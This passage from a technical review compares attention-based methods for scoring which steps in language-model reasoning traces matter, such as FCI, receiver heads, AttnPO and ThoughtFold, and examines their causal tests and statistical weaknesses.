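Neither kurtosis nor distance directly measures whether a step was useful. *AttnPO* describes a selection method that uses labeled examples. The researchers sampled traces from two R1-Distill-Qwen models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 300 problems that the smaller model almost always solved. They chose easy problems because exploration that looks redundant on a hard problem may still help the model reach the answer. Three other language models labeled each step as essential or redundant, and the researchers kept only the steps on which all three agreed. Agreement before this filter was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.59 for the smaller model's traces and 0.64 for the larger one's, where 1 is perfect agreement).

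*AttnPO* counts only attention from the final solution that the model writes after its reasoning. For each head, a step's score is the total attention it receives from the solution's tokens, divided by the number of tokens in the step. The researchers then paired every essential step in a trace with every redundant one and counted how often the essential step had the higher score. A head that scored steps at random would get about 50% of the pairs right.

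The best head got 95% right in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one. Only a few heads exceeded 90%, and most were at or below chance. *AttnPO* calls the good ones key-focus heads and reports that they are mainly in the middle and late layers.

A head can do worse than chance if it favors recent text. Redundant steps are often extra checks that the model makes after it has found the answer, so they tend to come late in the trace, and such a head would give them more attention than the essential steps before them. Position could also help a head that favors early steps, so some of the 95% may come from position instead of content. The figures for the best heads are also probably slightly high, because the researchers measured them on the same traces they used to find those heads.

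Averaging the scores of several good heads improved accuracy only slightly, and adding more heads soon stopped helping or made it worse. This happened whether the researchers added heads in order of individual accuracy or chose each new head by how much it improved the group. They settled on three heads per model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, all three are in layer 22.

The selected heads also remained good choices after further training. The researchers trained both models with a reward for shorter answers and measured the heads' accuracies again after 500 and 1,000 training steps. The new accuracies correlated with the original ones at 0.88 to 0.93. A team can therefore choose the heads once, before training, and keep using them. But it still needs labeled traces for each new model, while the other methods don't need any.

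### One layer instead of selected heads

*ThoughtFold* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule for a similar purpose, finding steps that a model could leave out. It takes attention from one layer in the middle of the network and scores each step by the average weight from the answer's tokens to the step's tokens. The formula has no term for individual heads, so the method presumably averages all the heads in that layer.

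Averaging the heads in the middle layer saves the work of finding good heads, but may lose much of their signal. *ThoughtFold* and *AttnPO* both use R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has 28 layers. Its middle layer is around the 14th, but the three heads that *AttnPO* selected are all in layer 22. If most heads in the middle layer are uninformative, averaging them would dilute the signal from the others.

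*ThoughtFold* can tolerate a rough score because it uses attention only to propose which steps to remove. The model then answers from the shortened trace, and the method accepts the cut only if at least three of four attempts are correct. Choosing steps by attention still did somewhat better than choosing them at random, in both accuracy and length. FCI has no such check, so errors in its ranking carry over into whatever uses the ranking.

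### Which later text counts

The five methods therefore differ in two ways at once, in the heads they use and in the later text whose attention they count.

| Method | Heads combined | Basis for choosing them | Later text that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (FCI) | The highest-scoring head for each step | Size of the column sum | Every step at least 4 later |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Average of 16, 32 or 64 | Kurtosis | Every sentence at least 4 later |
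| Li and colleagues (FAI) | Average of 30% | Mean look-back distance | Tokens 10 to 50 later in training, or all later tokens in the analysis |
| *AttnPO* | Average of 3 | Accuracy on labeled steps | Final solution only |
| *ThoughtFold* | One middle layer | Place in the network | Answer only |

Measuring only the attention that steps receive from the final solution or answer removes the advantage of early steps, because every step is then scored from the same later tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly would give all steps the same score, but the proximity effect remains.

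The restriction also changes what the score measures. Because a final solution usually restates earlier results, the heads that find essential steps may be the ones the model uses to copy them. A step that redirected the reasoning might receive little attention from the final solution. In the eight-step example, suppose step 8 is the final solution. Step 3 would still rank first, because step 8 attends to it strongly. If step 7 were the only step that attended to it, step 3 would tie with the others, even though it may have shaped step 7 and therefore the answer.

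We can learn little about FCI from the accuracy of key-focus heads, because the labels separate steps that a solution needs from steps it doesn't, while FCI is meant to find steps that shape the rest of the reasoning. For example, a doubt that leads the model to go back and correct an error could strongly influence the later reasoning but never appear in the final solution.

### The case for and against the maximum

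Liu and colleagues do not explain why they take the maximum when defining FCI, but one reasonable argument is that if the model retrieves earlier steps through only a few heads, an average over all heads will mostly measure the other heads. The results in *AttnPO* are consistent with retrieval through only a few heads, as are the small groups of high-kurtosis heads in both models that Bogdan and colleagues studied.

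The maximum is also convenient because it needs no labels, no reference traces and no decision about how many heads to keep. It can also adapt to each trace. Bogdan and colleagues found that the heads that narrow their attention most vary somewhat between responses, so a fixed list could leave out a head that matters in a particular response.

The main objection is that one unusual head can decide the result. Suppose the example had an eleventh head whose entries are all 0.01, except that steps 6, 7 and 8 each give 0.20 to step 2. Perhaps step 2 contains a line break that this head always attends to. The head's sum for step 2 is 0.60, so FCI now ranks step 2 above step 3. The mean of the column means still ranks step 3 first, by 0.067 to 0.060.

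With hundreds of heads, there are many chances for this to happen. If the scores for a step were independent draws from a bell curve, the highest of 336 would on average be about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,920 about 3.4. Real heads are not independent, so the effect is smaller but in the same direction. A larger model can therefore have higher FCI scores just because it has more heads, so comparing the raw scores of two models could be misleading.

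The finding that a few heads carry most of the useful information is a good reason not to average all the heads, but it does not show that the head with the largest sum is one of those few. *AttnPO* tested the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues used for FCI and found that attention from most of its heads did not distinguish essential steps from redundant ones. That test used a different part of the text and a different idea of importance, but it gives some reason to doubt a rule that lets any of the 336 heads set a step's score.

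One quick check is to record which head sets each step's score and recompute the ranking without that head. In the example, step 2 would fall from 0.60 to 0.15 and step 3 from 0.56 to 0.10. This shows that each score depends on a single head, but not which of the two heads tracks the reasoning. Testing the heads on other traces would not settle this either, because a head that always attends to line breaks is as consistent as one that always attends to plans. To tell them apart, a researcher has to read the high-scoring steps, or change those steps and measure the effect.

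## Which steps receive the most attention

If high attention scores mark meaningful steps, those steps should have something in common. Bogdan and colleagues sorted the sentences in their traces into types and compared how much receiver-head attention each type gets. Liu and colleagues looked at the high-scoring steps in a single response. Both groups report that most high-scoring steps organize the work, for example by making a plan or checking a result.

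### Eight types of sentence

The types describe a sentence's role in solving the problem. Bogdan and colleagues illustrate them with a question about the area of a circle.

| Type | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Active computation | "Substituting r = 5: A = π × 5² = 25π." | 32.7% |
| Fact retrieval | "The formula for the area of a circle is A = πr²." | 20.1% |
| Plan generation | "I'll solve this by applying the area formula." | 15.5% |
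| Uncertainty management | "Wait, I made a mistake earlier." | 14.0% |
| Result consolidation | "So the area is 25π square cm" | about 15% with self-checking |
| Self-checking | "Let me verify: πr² = π × 5² = 25π." | about 15% with result consolidation |
| Problem setup | "I need to find the area of a circle with radius 5 cm." | 2.4% |
| Final answer emission | "Therefore, the answer is" | 0.7% |

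OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the labels, and some of the types overlap. Its instructions defined uncertainty management as including "proposing alternative plans," which is hard to tell apart from planning. In the trace about the base-16 number 66666, GPT-4o labeled "Let me check that" as uncertainty management but "Wait, let me check my calculations again" as self-checking. It labeled "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted" as planning, although the sentence explains an error. A small follow-up on one problem, *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, also found sentences labeled as planning that contained phrases like "wait" and "let me check," and suggested that the automatic labels might be wrong.

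Bogdan and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could predict each sentence's label from the model's last-layer activations. It correctly identified 79% of uncertainty sentences and 74% of computations, but only about 60% of planning sentences. The labels therefore reflect something the model represents internally, though the classifier may partly be detecting words such as "wait."

Planning, uncertainty and self-checking steps can be mistaken for one another, so it is hard to say which of the three gets the most attention. These mistakes matter less when comparing the three with computation steps, which are easier to recognize.

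### Attention by type

In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences received the most attention from receiver heads. Computation sentences received very little, although they are the most common type. The same three types ranked highest in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

The differences looked smaller in the Llama model, so the researchers ran paired t-tests, which check whether the difference between two sentence types within each response is consistent across responses. Planning, uncertainty and self-checking each scored significantly higher than both fact retrieval and computation (p ≤ 0.01 in all six comparisons). Rewriting planning and uncertainty sentences with the model also tends to change the final answer more than rewriting computations does, but self-checking sentences have less effect.

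Pairing keeps differences between whole traces, such as length, from distorting the comparison, but it doesn't correct for where sentences occur within a trace. Self-checking sentences mostly come in the second half, where the proximity effect can raise their scores.

Sentence length could also affect the scores. These scores average attention over all of a sentence's tokens, so a head that attends only to the final period will give short sentences higher scores. If the period gets a weight of 0.06 and the other tokens get zero, a six-token sentence averages 0.01 and a 30-token sentence only 0.002. Short remarks such as "Let me check that" would then score higher than long calculations, even if the content of the sentences had no effect on the head's attention. Comparing sentence types at similar lengths and positions would show how much of the difference between types remains.

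Computations may also score low even when their results matter, because models often repeat results. The number 419,430 appears in nine of the first 74 sentences of the 66666 trace, so the model can later get it from any of them. Attention to the number may be split between the copies, leaving a low score for the sentence where the model first computed it.

### Attention peaks in the base-16 problem

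The 66666 trace illustrates these patterns. The model first gets 20 bits, then raises the possibility that a leading zero might affect the count. In sentence 13, it decides to convert the number to decimal instead.

The conversion gives 419,430. A whole number N has floor(log₂ N) + 1 bits, where "floor" means rounding down. Since 419,430 lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), its base-2 logarithm is between 18 and 19, and the formula gives 18 + 1 = 19 bits. This conflicts with the earlier answer of 20, so the model repeats its calculations to find the mistake.

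Bogdan and colleagues use peaks in receiver-head attention to divide this work into chunks. The table combines their account with example peaks from Bogdan and Macar.

| Sentences | What the model does | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Gets 20 bits, then has doubts | None listed |
| 13–19 | Sets up the decimal conversion | None listed |
| 20–33 | Computes 419,430 | 20: "Let me compute each term:" |
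| 34–41 | Gets 19 bits | 34: gives the formula for the number of bits |
| 42–45 | Notices the conflict | 42: recalls the earlier answer of 20 |
| 46–58 | Repeats the decimal conversion | 46: "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
| 59–62 | Accepts the result and rechecks the powers of two | 59: "That seems correct." |
| 63–73 | Gets 19 again and tries to explain the conflict | 64: recalls the answer of 20 again |

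The chunks make sense, and five of the six attention peaks come at the start of one. But the researchers defined the chunks around high-attention sentences, so this match is not independent evidence that attention follows the structure of the reasoning. A better test would be to have people divide the trace without seeing the attention scores and then check whether their divisions fall at the peaks. They would probably start a new chunk at sentence 13, where the model changes its approach, but that sentence is not a listed peak.

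Four of the six peaks are planning, uncertainty or self-checking sentences, although these types make up only 22 of the 74 sentences. None of the peaks is a computation, though 24 of the sentences are. This fits the pattern across all the traces, but six sentences picked at random would include no computations about 9% of the time. The comparison across 20 traces is much stronger evidence than this example.

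### High-FCI steps in a second trace

Liu and colleagues illustrate FCI with the response about three-digit numbers divisible by both 11 and 5. The model works out that these are the multiples of 55 from 110 to 990. It uses a formula to count 17 of them, lists all 17 to confirm this, and then derives the same answer with algebra.

The researchers' chart of FCI scores labels several steps, which begin:

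- "Alright, so the next step is"
- "Number of terms ="
- "Let me compute that."
- "Then,"
- "Wait, let me verify that."
- "Alternatively, maybe using"

Liu and colleagues conclude that most steps with high or peak scores involve reasoning behaviors such as planning and self-verification. Four of the labeled steps fit this description. FCI also picks out some steps that Bogdan and colleagues would probably classify as fact retrieval or computation. For example, "Number of terms =" introduces a formula, and "Then," begins a line of arithmetic.

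Three of the four organizing steps introduce something new: the search for the smallest and largest multiples, the check by listing, and the second derivation. The fourth, "Let me compute that," starts the arithmetic. As in the 66666 trace, high scores often occur where the response moves from one part of the work to the next. The "Alternatively" step scores high even though it comes past the middle of the response and summing attention tends to favor early steps.

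This is a qualitative reading of one trace, and the chart labels only high-scoring steps. To establish a pattern, the researchers would also need to report how often low-scoring steps involve planning or checking. At least two other steps in the response express doubt, beginning "Wait, hold on" and "Wait, no," but the chart labels neither. Liu and colleagues calculate average FCI for whole problems to filter out easy ones, but those averages don't show which kinds of step score high.

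### Do these phrases carry content or mark a boundary?

The sentence "Let me compute that" contains no numbers or method, and a reader could follow the calculation without it. It is therefore not obvious why later steps would attend to it.

One explanation is that the phrase carries information beyond its words. When the model processes "that," its earlier layers add information from the preceding text to the token's vector. The vector could then contain a summary of the formula and of what remains to be done, and later steps could retrieve this summary instead of going back to the formula.

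The other explanation is that some heads attend to places where a new part of the text begins, perhaps because of a line break or a familiar opening such as "Wait." The phrase would then mark a boundary, and the attention might have little effect on what the model writes next.

The peaks in the 66666 trace partly support both explanations. Sentences 20, 46 and 59 have three to seven words each and contain almost no information about the problem. Sentences 34, 42 and 64 are much longer. One gives the formula the model is about to use, and the other two describe the conflict it is trying to resolve. These three are obviously useful for later text, so their content could explain the attention they get.

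The word "Wait" alone may not be enough for a step to receive high attention, since two "Wait" steps in the trace about multiples of 55 are unlabeled. Both re-examine a multiple the model has just found, whereas "Wait, let me verify that" begins a new check. This is weak evidence, because an unlabeled step could still have a fairly high score.

Li and colleagues found that short-range heads produce a sawtooth pattern near the diagonal of the attention table that follows phrase boundaries. The gap in FCI mostly excludes this pattern, but a single head that attends to distant paragraph breaks could still produce a high score.

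Some evidence suggests that attention to meaningful parts of a trace is associated with good reasoning. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) examined how a model's answer attends to the reasoning before it. In correct solutions, attention moved forward through the trace and stayed concentrated on key points, while in incorrect ones it was diffuse and irregular. Steering models toward the pattern found in correct solutions consistently improved accuracy. But the study measured attention from the answer, so it doesn't explain why later reasoning steps would attend to "Let me compute that."

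Researchers could first check which tokens within a high-scoring step receive the attention. If nearly all of it goes to a period or line break, the boundary explanation becomes more likely, although punctuation tokens can also hold information about the preceding text. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the information those tokens hold and see whether the later text changes.

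### Legal verdicts

Mathematical reasoning has a lot of explicit planning and checking, so the types of steps that receive the most attention might differ in other subjects. One of the few attempts to find out is the LessWrong post on legal cases by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, which found strong links between adjacent sentences. The post came from a five-day project at the end of a training program.

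The researchers used Claude 4.5 Opus to write 92 criminal cases with ambiguous evidence. In one, the police find 47 grams of cocaine in a man's apartment. This is above the 28-gram threshold at which the law presumes intent to sell, but he says it was for his own use. A reasoning model gave a verdict of guilty or innocent in each case. The researchers concentrated on the 18 cases in which it reached each verdict at least three times in ten attempts.

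When JeaniceK and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite its reasoning starting from different sentences, the sentences that most affected the verdict were generally fact retrieval, not planning or uncertainty. They suggest that a legal judgment depends more on bringing many facts together than on following a strict sequence of steps. Fact retrieval was also common in the traces, which may be the only reason some of these sentences rank so high.

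Recent sentences received the most attention, whether or not they affected the verdict, and most of the influential sentences received less than average. The correlation between attention and influence was only 0.23. The sentence that gave the verdict did not consistently attend to the influential sentences either.

This result is weak evidence about FCI or receiver-head scores. The researchers averaged attention across the whole trace, apparently without a minimum distance between sentences, so attention to nearby text could easily dominate the average. Their example also comes from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, run on only five cases with 10 continuations instead of 100. With so few continuations, the estimates of influence are noisy, which would weaken any correlation.

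They did find receiver heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mostly in layers 19 to 31 of 32. These heads attended to the same particular sentences from many later points, much as they do in mathematics. Bogdan and colleagues found no concentration in late layers when they studied the same model on mathematical problems, so the location of these heads may depend on the subject or on details of the analysis.

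Repeated wording makes the long-range links in these traces harder to interpret. In the cocaine case, removing sentence 3 had a clear effect on the model's predictions for sentence 19. Both sentences contain the words "The prosecution says" and mention the threshold, so the model may have been copying a familiar phrase instead of drawing on an earlier argument. The post does not compare receiver-head attention across sentence types, so we don't know whether, in legal reasoning, these heads attend more to planning or to the facts that seem to decide the verdict.

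## Experiments that hide or rewrite high-scoring steps

To find out whether high-scoring steps affect the rest of a trace, researchers have to change something and measure the result. The published experiments change the text, later tokens' attention to part of it, or the heads that carry this attention.

| Experiment | What changes | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption (Liu and colleagues) | Attention to one step | Accuracy of the final answer |
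| Resampling (Bogdan and colleagues) | One sentence and all the text after it | Final answers and later sentences |
| Attention suppression (Bogdan and colleagues) | Attention to one sentence, with the text unchanged | Predictions for each later token |
| Head removal (Bogdan and colleagues) | Up to 512 heads | Accuracy of the final answer |
| Token replacement (Li and colleagues) | One token and all the text after it | Overlap between the old and new text |

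Only disruption and suppression interfere with the attention a step receives. Resampling and token replacement change the words, so they also measure effects that pass through the steps in between. Head removal tests whether the heads matter, not whether the sentences they attend to do.

### Hiding one step from the rest of the response

Liu and colleagues tested FCI on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with AIME competition problems. In each response, they picked one step at random from the top 20% by FCI, the bottom 80% by FCI, or the top 20% by entropy (the model's uncertainty about the next token). They set the attention values for that step to zero and measured how often the final answer was correct. Accuracy fell most for the top-FCI steps, less for the high-entropy steps, and least for the bottom 80% by FCI.

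The preprint by Liu and colleagues reports eight attempts at each problem from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which is 480 attempts per group, since each year has 30 problems. The conference version reports four attempts at each problem from AIME 2024, or 120 per group, although its chart caption names both years.

Neither text gives the exact accuracies, but the chart in the conference version puts an upper limit on them. Its axis ends at 0.35 of the original accuracy, so even the mildest disruption removed about two thirds of the model's accuracy. In the paper's main evaluation, the undisrupted model solves 28.3% of AIME 2024 problems and 23.0% of AIME 2025 problems, so all three groups probably scored below 10%. At an accuracy of 8%, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points with 120 attempts each, or 1.8 with 480. The real uncertainty is probably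 larger, because repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent.

Hiding one ordinary step did surprisingly large damage in the disruption test, and another experiment suggests that much of that damage came from the method of hiding the step, not from the loss of its content. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* describes deleting sentences from correct solutions by the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers tried the sentences in random order and kept a deletion only if the model still gave the right answer in at least four of five attempts and the shortened text remained plausible to the model. They could delete 70% of the sentences on one set of problems and 74% on another. The comparison is loose, because those problems were easier than AIME and a sentence is often shorter than a block between blank lines.

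One possible cause is a change in the total attention. If the researchers set the weights to zero after softmax without rescaling the others, the weights would no longer sum to 1 and the head's output could shrink. If they blocked the step before softmax, the way the causal mask blocks future tokens, softmax would redistribute its attention among the remaining tokens. Neither version of the paper specifies the method, or which layers and heads it covered.

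Without rescaling, zeroing a high-scoring step also removes more attention. Zeroing a step that receives 0.30 of a token's attention leaves a total of 0.70, while zeroing one that receives 0.01 leaves 0.99. Zeroing high-FCI steps could therefore do more damage even if their content were useless. A good control would remove the same total attention from other parts of the text.

Liu and colleagues also divided the disruptions into five groups by position and found that accuracy was lower when the disruption came earlier. This matters because summing attention favors early steps, so the top-FCI group probably contained more of them. Neither version describes matching the FCI groups by position.

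The position of the disrupted steps could account for a sizable difference in accuracy. Suppose accuracy rises evenly from 6% for disruptions in the first fifth of a response to 11% in the last fifth, which would fit the paper's chart. If all the top-FCI steps were in the first fifth, disrupting them would leave an accuracy of 6%, a third lower than the 9.1% average for the rest, even though the content of the steps plays no role in the example. The real overlap between high-FCI and early steps is smaller, because some high-FCI steps come late. Early disruptions may also do more damage partly because early steps have higher FCI. Comparing high- and low-FCI steps within each fifth would help separate the two explanations, and might require only a new analysis of the existing results.

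### Rewriting a sentence and everything after it

Resampling avoids artificial changes to attention, because the model writes all the new text in the normal way. Bogdan and colleagues used ten mathematics problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved 25% to 75% of the time, so that both right and wrong answers were common. To measure the importance of a sentence, they:

1. Kept the text before the sentence and had the model write the rest 100 times, including a replacement for the sentence.
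2. Kept the text up to and including the sentence and had the model write the rest 100 times.
3. Discarded the replacements that were too similar in meaning to the original.
4. Compared the final answers in the two sets.

The difference between the two sets of answers is the sentence's counterfactual importance. The researchers calculate it as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

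importance = sum over all answers a of P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

P(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a when a different sentence replaces the original, and Q(a) is the share when the original is kept. Suppose 80% of continuations reach 19 and 20% reach 20 with the original sentence, but 40% reach 19 and 60% reach 20 with the replacement. The importance is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

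The filter for meaning can greatly change the importance estimate. Suppose 90 of the 100 replacements just paraphrase the original, and 80% of their continuations reach 19. The other ten change the meaning, and only 40% of their continuations reach 19. Without the filter, the overall share is 76%, close to 80%, so the importance is only 0.005. With the filter, it is 0.38, but this estimate rests on just ten continuations, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that such estimates are unreliable.

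The filter uses a small language model to turn each sentence into a vector, and keeps replacements whose cosine similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median similarity between originals and replacements. Replacements often differed in meaning for planning and uncertainty sentences, but less often for computations. The filter may also treat two calculations with different results as equivalent because their wording is nearly the same, and so discard the replacements that show why a calculation matters.

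Letting the model finish its reasoning also matters. An older approach interrupts the trace after each sentence and forces the model to answer immediately. Computations shift these forced answers most, because the model can't give a result it hasn't calculated yet. In the trace about the base-16 number 66666, this approach misses the importance of sentence 13, which proposes converting the number to decimal. Resampling detects it because the model has time to carry out the plan.

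Counterfactual importance can still miss ideas that the model brings back later. Macar and colleagues therefore define counterfactual++ importance, which compares answers only when the idea is absent from the entire trace. They also count the interventions needed to keep an idea out of the trace and call this number its resilience.

### How reliable are the resampling results?

Estimates from even 100 continuations are noisy. If the true chance of a given answer is 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, or about 7 for the difference between two such estimates. Testing 144 sentences one at a time at the usual 5% threshold would flag about seven by chance.

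Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* by analyzing each trace as a whole. They sampled 50 continuations at each step, with steps separated by blank lines, and measured how much the step raised or lowered the chance of reaching the trace's original answer. They then modeled this chance as a series of flat stretches separated by jumps. They counted a step as consequential only if, given the data, the probability that its jump was larger than 10 percentage points was at least 95%.

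Consequential steps were relatively rare. In one geometry solution, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer. A later step beginning "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment" revealed a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Both steps check earlier work, so a step's type alone doesn't show whether it matters.

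The study's results also differ from Bogdan and colleagues' finding that planning sentences matter more than computations. In correct answers by Qwen3-1.7B in its reasoning mode, computation and uncertainty management were the types of step most often consequential. The difference may arise because a small model makes more arithmetic errors, so a correct calculation is more likely to decide the outcome. The studies also used different problems, units of text and measures of importance.

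### What a correlation of 0.2 means for one sentence

To compare attention with resampling, Bogdan and colleagues measured each sentence's effect on later sentences. For each later sentence, they calculated how often one with roughly the same meaning appeared in continuations that kept the earlier sentence, then subtracted how often one appeared in continuations that replaced it.

One of their examples asks how many more 4s than 8s there are in the page numbers of a 488-page book. The plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a later sentence, "Starting with the 4's," by 0.39. Stating a total of 187 for the 4s lowered the probability of a later recheck by 0.22. (The total should have been 188, so the recheck could have caught the mistake.)

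For each sentence, the researchers averaged the absolute size of these effects, leaving out the nearest sentences. They compared this average with the sentence's average attention from the 64 heads with the highest kurtosis. The mean rank correlation was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.30), and the correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the sentences in the same order and 0 if their orders have no consistent relationship.

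The positive result in nearly every trace is good evidence of a real association, but the association is weak. If both scores followed bell curves, then in a random pair of sentences, the one with more attention would have the larger effect about 57% of the time. In a trace of 144 sentences, about nine (30%) of the 29 sentences in the top fifth by attention would also be in the top fifth by effect, compared with six (20%) by chance.

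The true relationship could be stronger, because noise in the resampling scores lowers the correlation. If half of their variation were noise, removing it would raise the correlation from 0.22 to about 0.31. Random errors also don't cancel out when the absolute sizes of the effects are averaged. Sentences with few usable replacements have larger random errors, so their average effects may look too large. This probably affects computations most, which would weaken the correlation because computations receive little attention.

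Position could instead make the correlation look too strong. The proximity effect can raise the attention scores of late sentences, and proximity may also raise their measured causal effects. Holding position constant would make the correlation more informative.

Comparing the whole ranking may also be the wrong test. If only a few steps have substantial effects, as Du and colleagues found, most of the ranking compares sentences that barely matter. Someone looking for decisive steps would learn more from the share of those steps that fall in the top fifth by attention. An attention score with a low overall correlation could do better on that measure than one with a higher correlation.

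None of these results directly measures FCI, which combines the heads differently. The correlation of 0.22 is also for effects on later sentences, and a sentence can change a lot of later text without changing the final answer.

### Blocking attention while keeping the text

Attention suppression is closer to what an attention score measures. Bogdan and colleagues block attention to a sentence in every layer and head, then compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without the block.

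The researchers calculate the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities at each token, take its logarithm, and average the results over each later sentence. The logarithm keeps one large change from dominating the average. For example, divergences of 0.001 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of about 0.05, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 0.01.

In the 66666 trace, hiding sentence 32, where the model first reaches 419,430, has an unusually large effect on sentence 59, which reads "That seems correct." Sentence 33 repeats the number and stays visible, so the model does not seem to treat the two copies as fully interchangeable. This shows that hiding a sentence can reveal a link that would be hard to identify from the words alone, but it is one example from a trace the researchers chose to study closely.

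The rank correlation between receiver-head attention and the average effect of suppression was 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28). It may be this low partly because the attention score covers only 64 of the model's 1,920 heads, while suppression blocks attention to a sentence in all of them. A sentence can receive little attention from those 64 heads and a lot from the others. Later tokens may also get the same information from other sentences.

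Suppression shares a weakness with the disruption test. Models do not normally process text containing a sentence they cannot attend to, so some of the changes in their predictions may be a reaction to this unfamiliar situation. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge the problem, so they checked suppression against resampling. The correlation between the two methods across pairs of sentences averaged 0.20 and was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. For pairs fewer than five sentences apart, the average rose to 0.34.

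The two causal methods therefore agree with each other about as weakly as attention agrees with either, so attention alone may not explain the low correlations. Resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects, while suppression is meant to measure only direct ones, so even a perfect measure of direct influence might not correlate strongly with resampling. The stronger agreement at short distances fits this explanation, because nearby sentences have fewer sentences between them to carry indirect effects.

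### Removing receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues also tested whether R1-Distill-Qwen-14B needs its receiver heads to reach correct answers. They chose 32 problems that the model solved 10% to 90% of the time and ran it 16 times on each. They removed the 128, 256 or 512 heads with the highest kurtosis and compared the results with those from removing the same number of other heads from each layer. Matching by layer matters because this model's receiver heads are most common in late layers.

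| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without matched heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference to accuracy. With 512 removed, accuracy was 9.6 percentage points lower for receiver heads than for matched heads (p = .02). The confidence intervals for the two accuracies overlap (17.2% to 38.2% for receiver heads and 27.5% to 47.1% for matched heads), but the test compares results on the same problems, so it is more sensitive. The gap is about the same without the responses that reached the length limit before giving an answer. The result is only moderately strong, because the researchers tested three numbers of heads and found a clear difference for just one.

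Removing the matched heads lowered accuracy by 26.8 points, nearly three quarters of the 36.4-point drop from removing receiver heads. Most of the damage therefore comes from losing over a quarter of the model's heads, regardless of which ones. In some late layers, more than half the heads counted as receiver heads, so there were not enough others for a separate control group. The researchers used the heads with the lowest kurtosis in those layers, so some heads were in both groups. This overlap could make the measured gap between the two drops too small.

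The experiment provides little evidence about the heads that produce the attention scores. Removing 512 heads produced a clear gap, but Bogdan and colleagues use only 16 to 64 to score sentences. The model may be able to compensate for losing such a small group. The researchers suggest that long traces give it many chances to correct errors, which could explain why they had to remove so many heads to see a large effect.

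A small follow-up experiment on LessWrong tested whether removing receiver heads changes which sentences matter. Removing 20 receiver heads roughly doubled the counterfactual importance of planning sentences and lowered that of computations. Removing 20 random heads lowered the importance of all but one sentence type, but the post is inconsistent about which type was the exception. The experiment covered a single problem with 12 continuations, where Bogdan and colleagues used 100, so the changes could easily be noise.

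Even a clear result from removing receiver heads would not show whether the model depends on the sentences those heads favor. A head can attend strongly to a plan and also serve another useful function elsewhere in the text, and removing the head stops both. To test for dependence on the sentences, researchers could block only the attention from receiver heads to high-scoring sentences, then compare the effect with blocking the same amount of attention to low-scoring ones.

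### Replacing one token

Li and colleagues tested their token-level score, FAI, by changing single tokens in Qwen3-4B-Base's answers to 70 grade-school math problems. At a chosen position, they inserted each of the model's most likely next tokens in turn. The model continued from there, always choosing its most likely next token. To compare the old and new continuations, the researchers divided the number of distinct content words found in both by the number found in either.

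The average overlap was 0.534 after replacing high-FAI tokens and 0.631 after replacing low-FAI tokens. Replacing high-FAI tokens produced the lower overlap in 87% of trials, but the average difference was modest. If each continuation had 50 distinct content words, these overlaps would correspond to about 35 shared words in the high-FAI case and 39 in the low-FAI case.

Li and colleagues conclude that high-FAI tokens causally organize the reasoning that follows. However, they do not describe any control for token type, and their examples suggest that it matters. In one response, the model begins by planning to determine "how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days." Replacing the high-FAI token "much" with "long" makes the model calculate how long $50 of yogurt would last. Replacing the low-FAI token "over" with "in" leaves the rest of the response unchanged. A reader could predict this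 difference without seeing any attention weights, because the first replacement changes the question, while "in" means nearly the same as "over" here.

Entropy could also explain part of the result. Where a model is uncertain, its top candidates may lead to quite different continuations. Li and colleagues found that 52.5% of FAI peaks occurred at or just after tokens where the model attended unusually far back in the text, compared with 36.9% expected by chance. The average entropy at those tokens was 0.36, compared with 0.24 across all tokens. High-FAI tokens may therefore be close to points where the model was already uncertain.

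A fairer comparison would pair high- and low-FAI tokens of the same type, at similar positions and with similar entropy, and use replacements that change the meaning by similar amounts. Even then, a new token could affect the whole continuation just by changing the next few words. To test the long-range attention that FAI measures, researchers would have to leave the original token in place and block only the tokens at least ten positions later from attending to it.

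## Why attention and influence can come apart

Noise only partly explains why attention correlates so weakly with the causal measures. There are also specific reasons why a step can receive heavy attention but have little influence, or receive almost no attention but have a large influence.

### Attention sinks

In each head, a token's attention weights must sum to 1, even when no earlier token matches its query well. Models tend to put the surplus on a few tokens with little content, called attention sinks. The first token is the usual example. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) credits this explanation to a 2023 paper by Xiao and colleagues.

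In the ten-head example, adding one unusual head changed which step FCI ranks first, and a sink can have the same effect. Suppose that in the eleventh head, steps 5 to 8 each give step 1 a weight of 0.20, and all other entries are 0.01. The head's sum for step 1 is 0.80, more than the narrow head's 0.56 for step 3. Choosing heads by kurtosis wouldn't help, because the sink head and the narrow head both have a kurtosis of 2.33. Each head gives one step a high column mean and the other three steps equal, low means.

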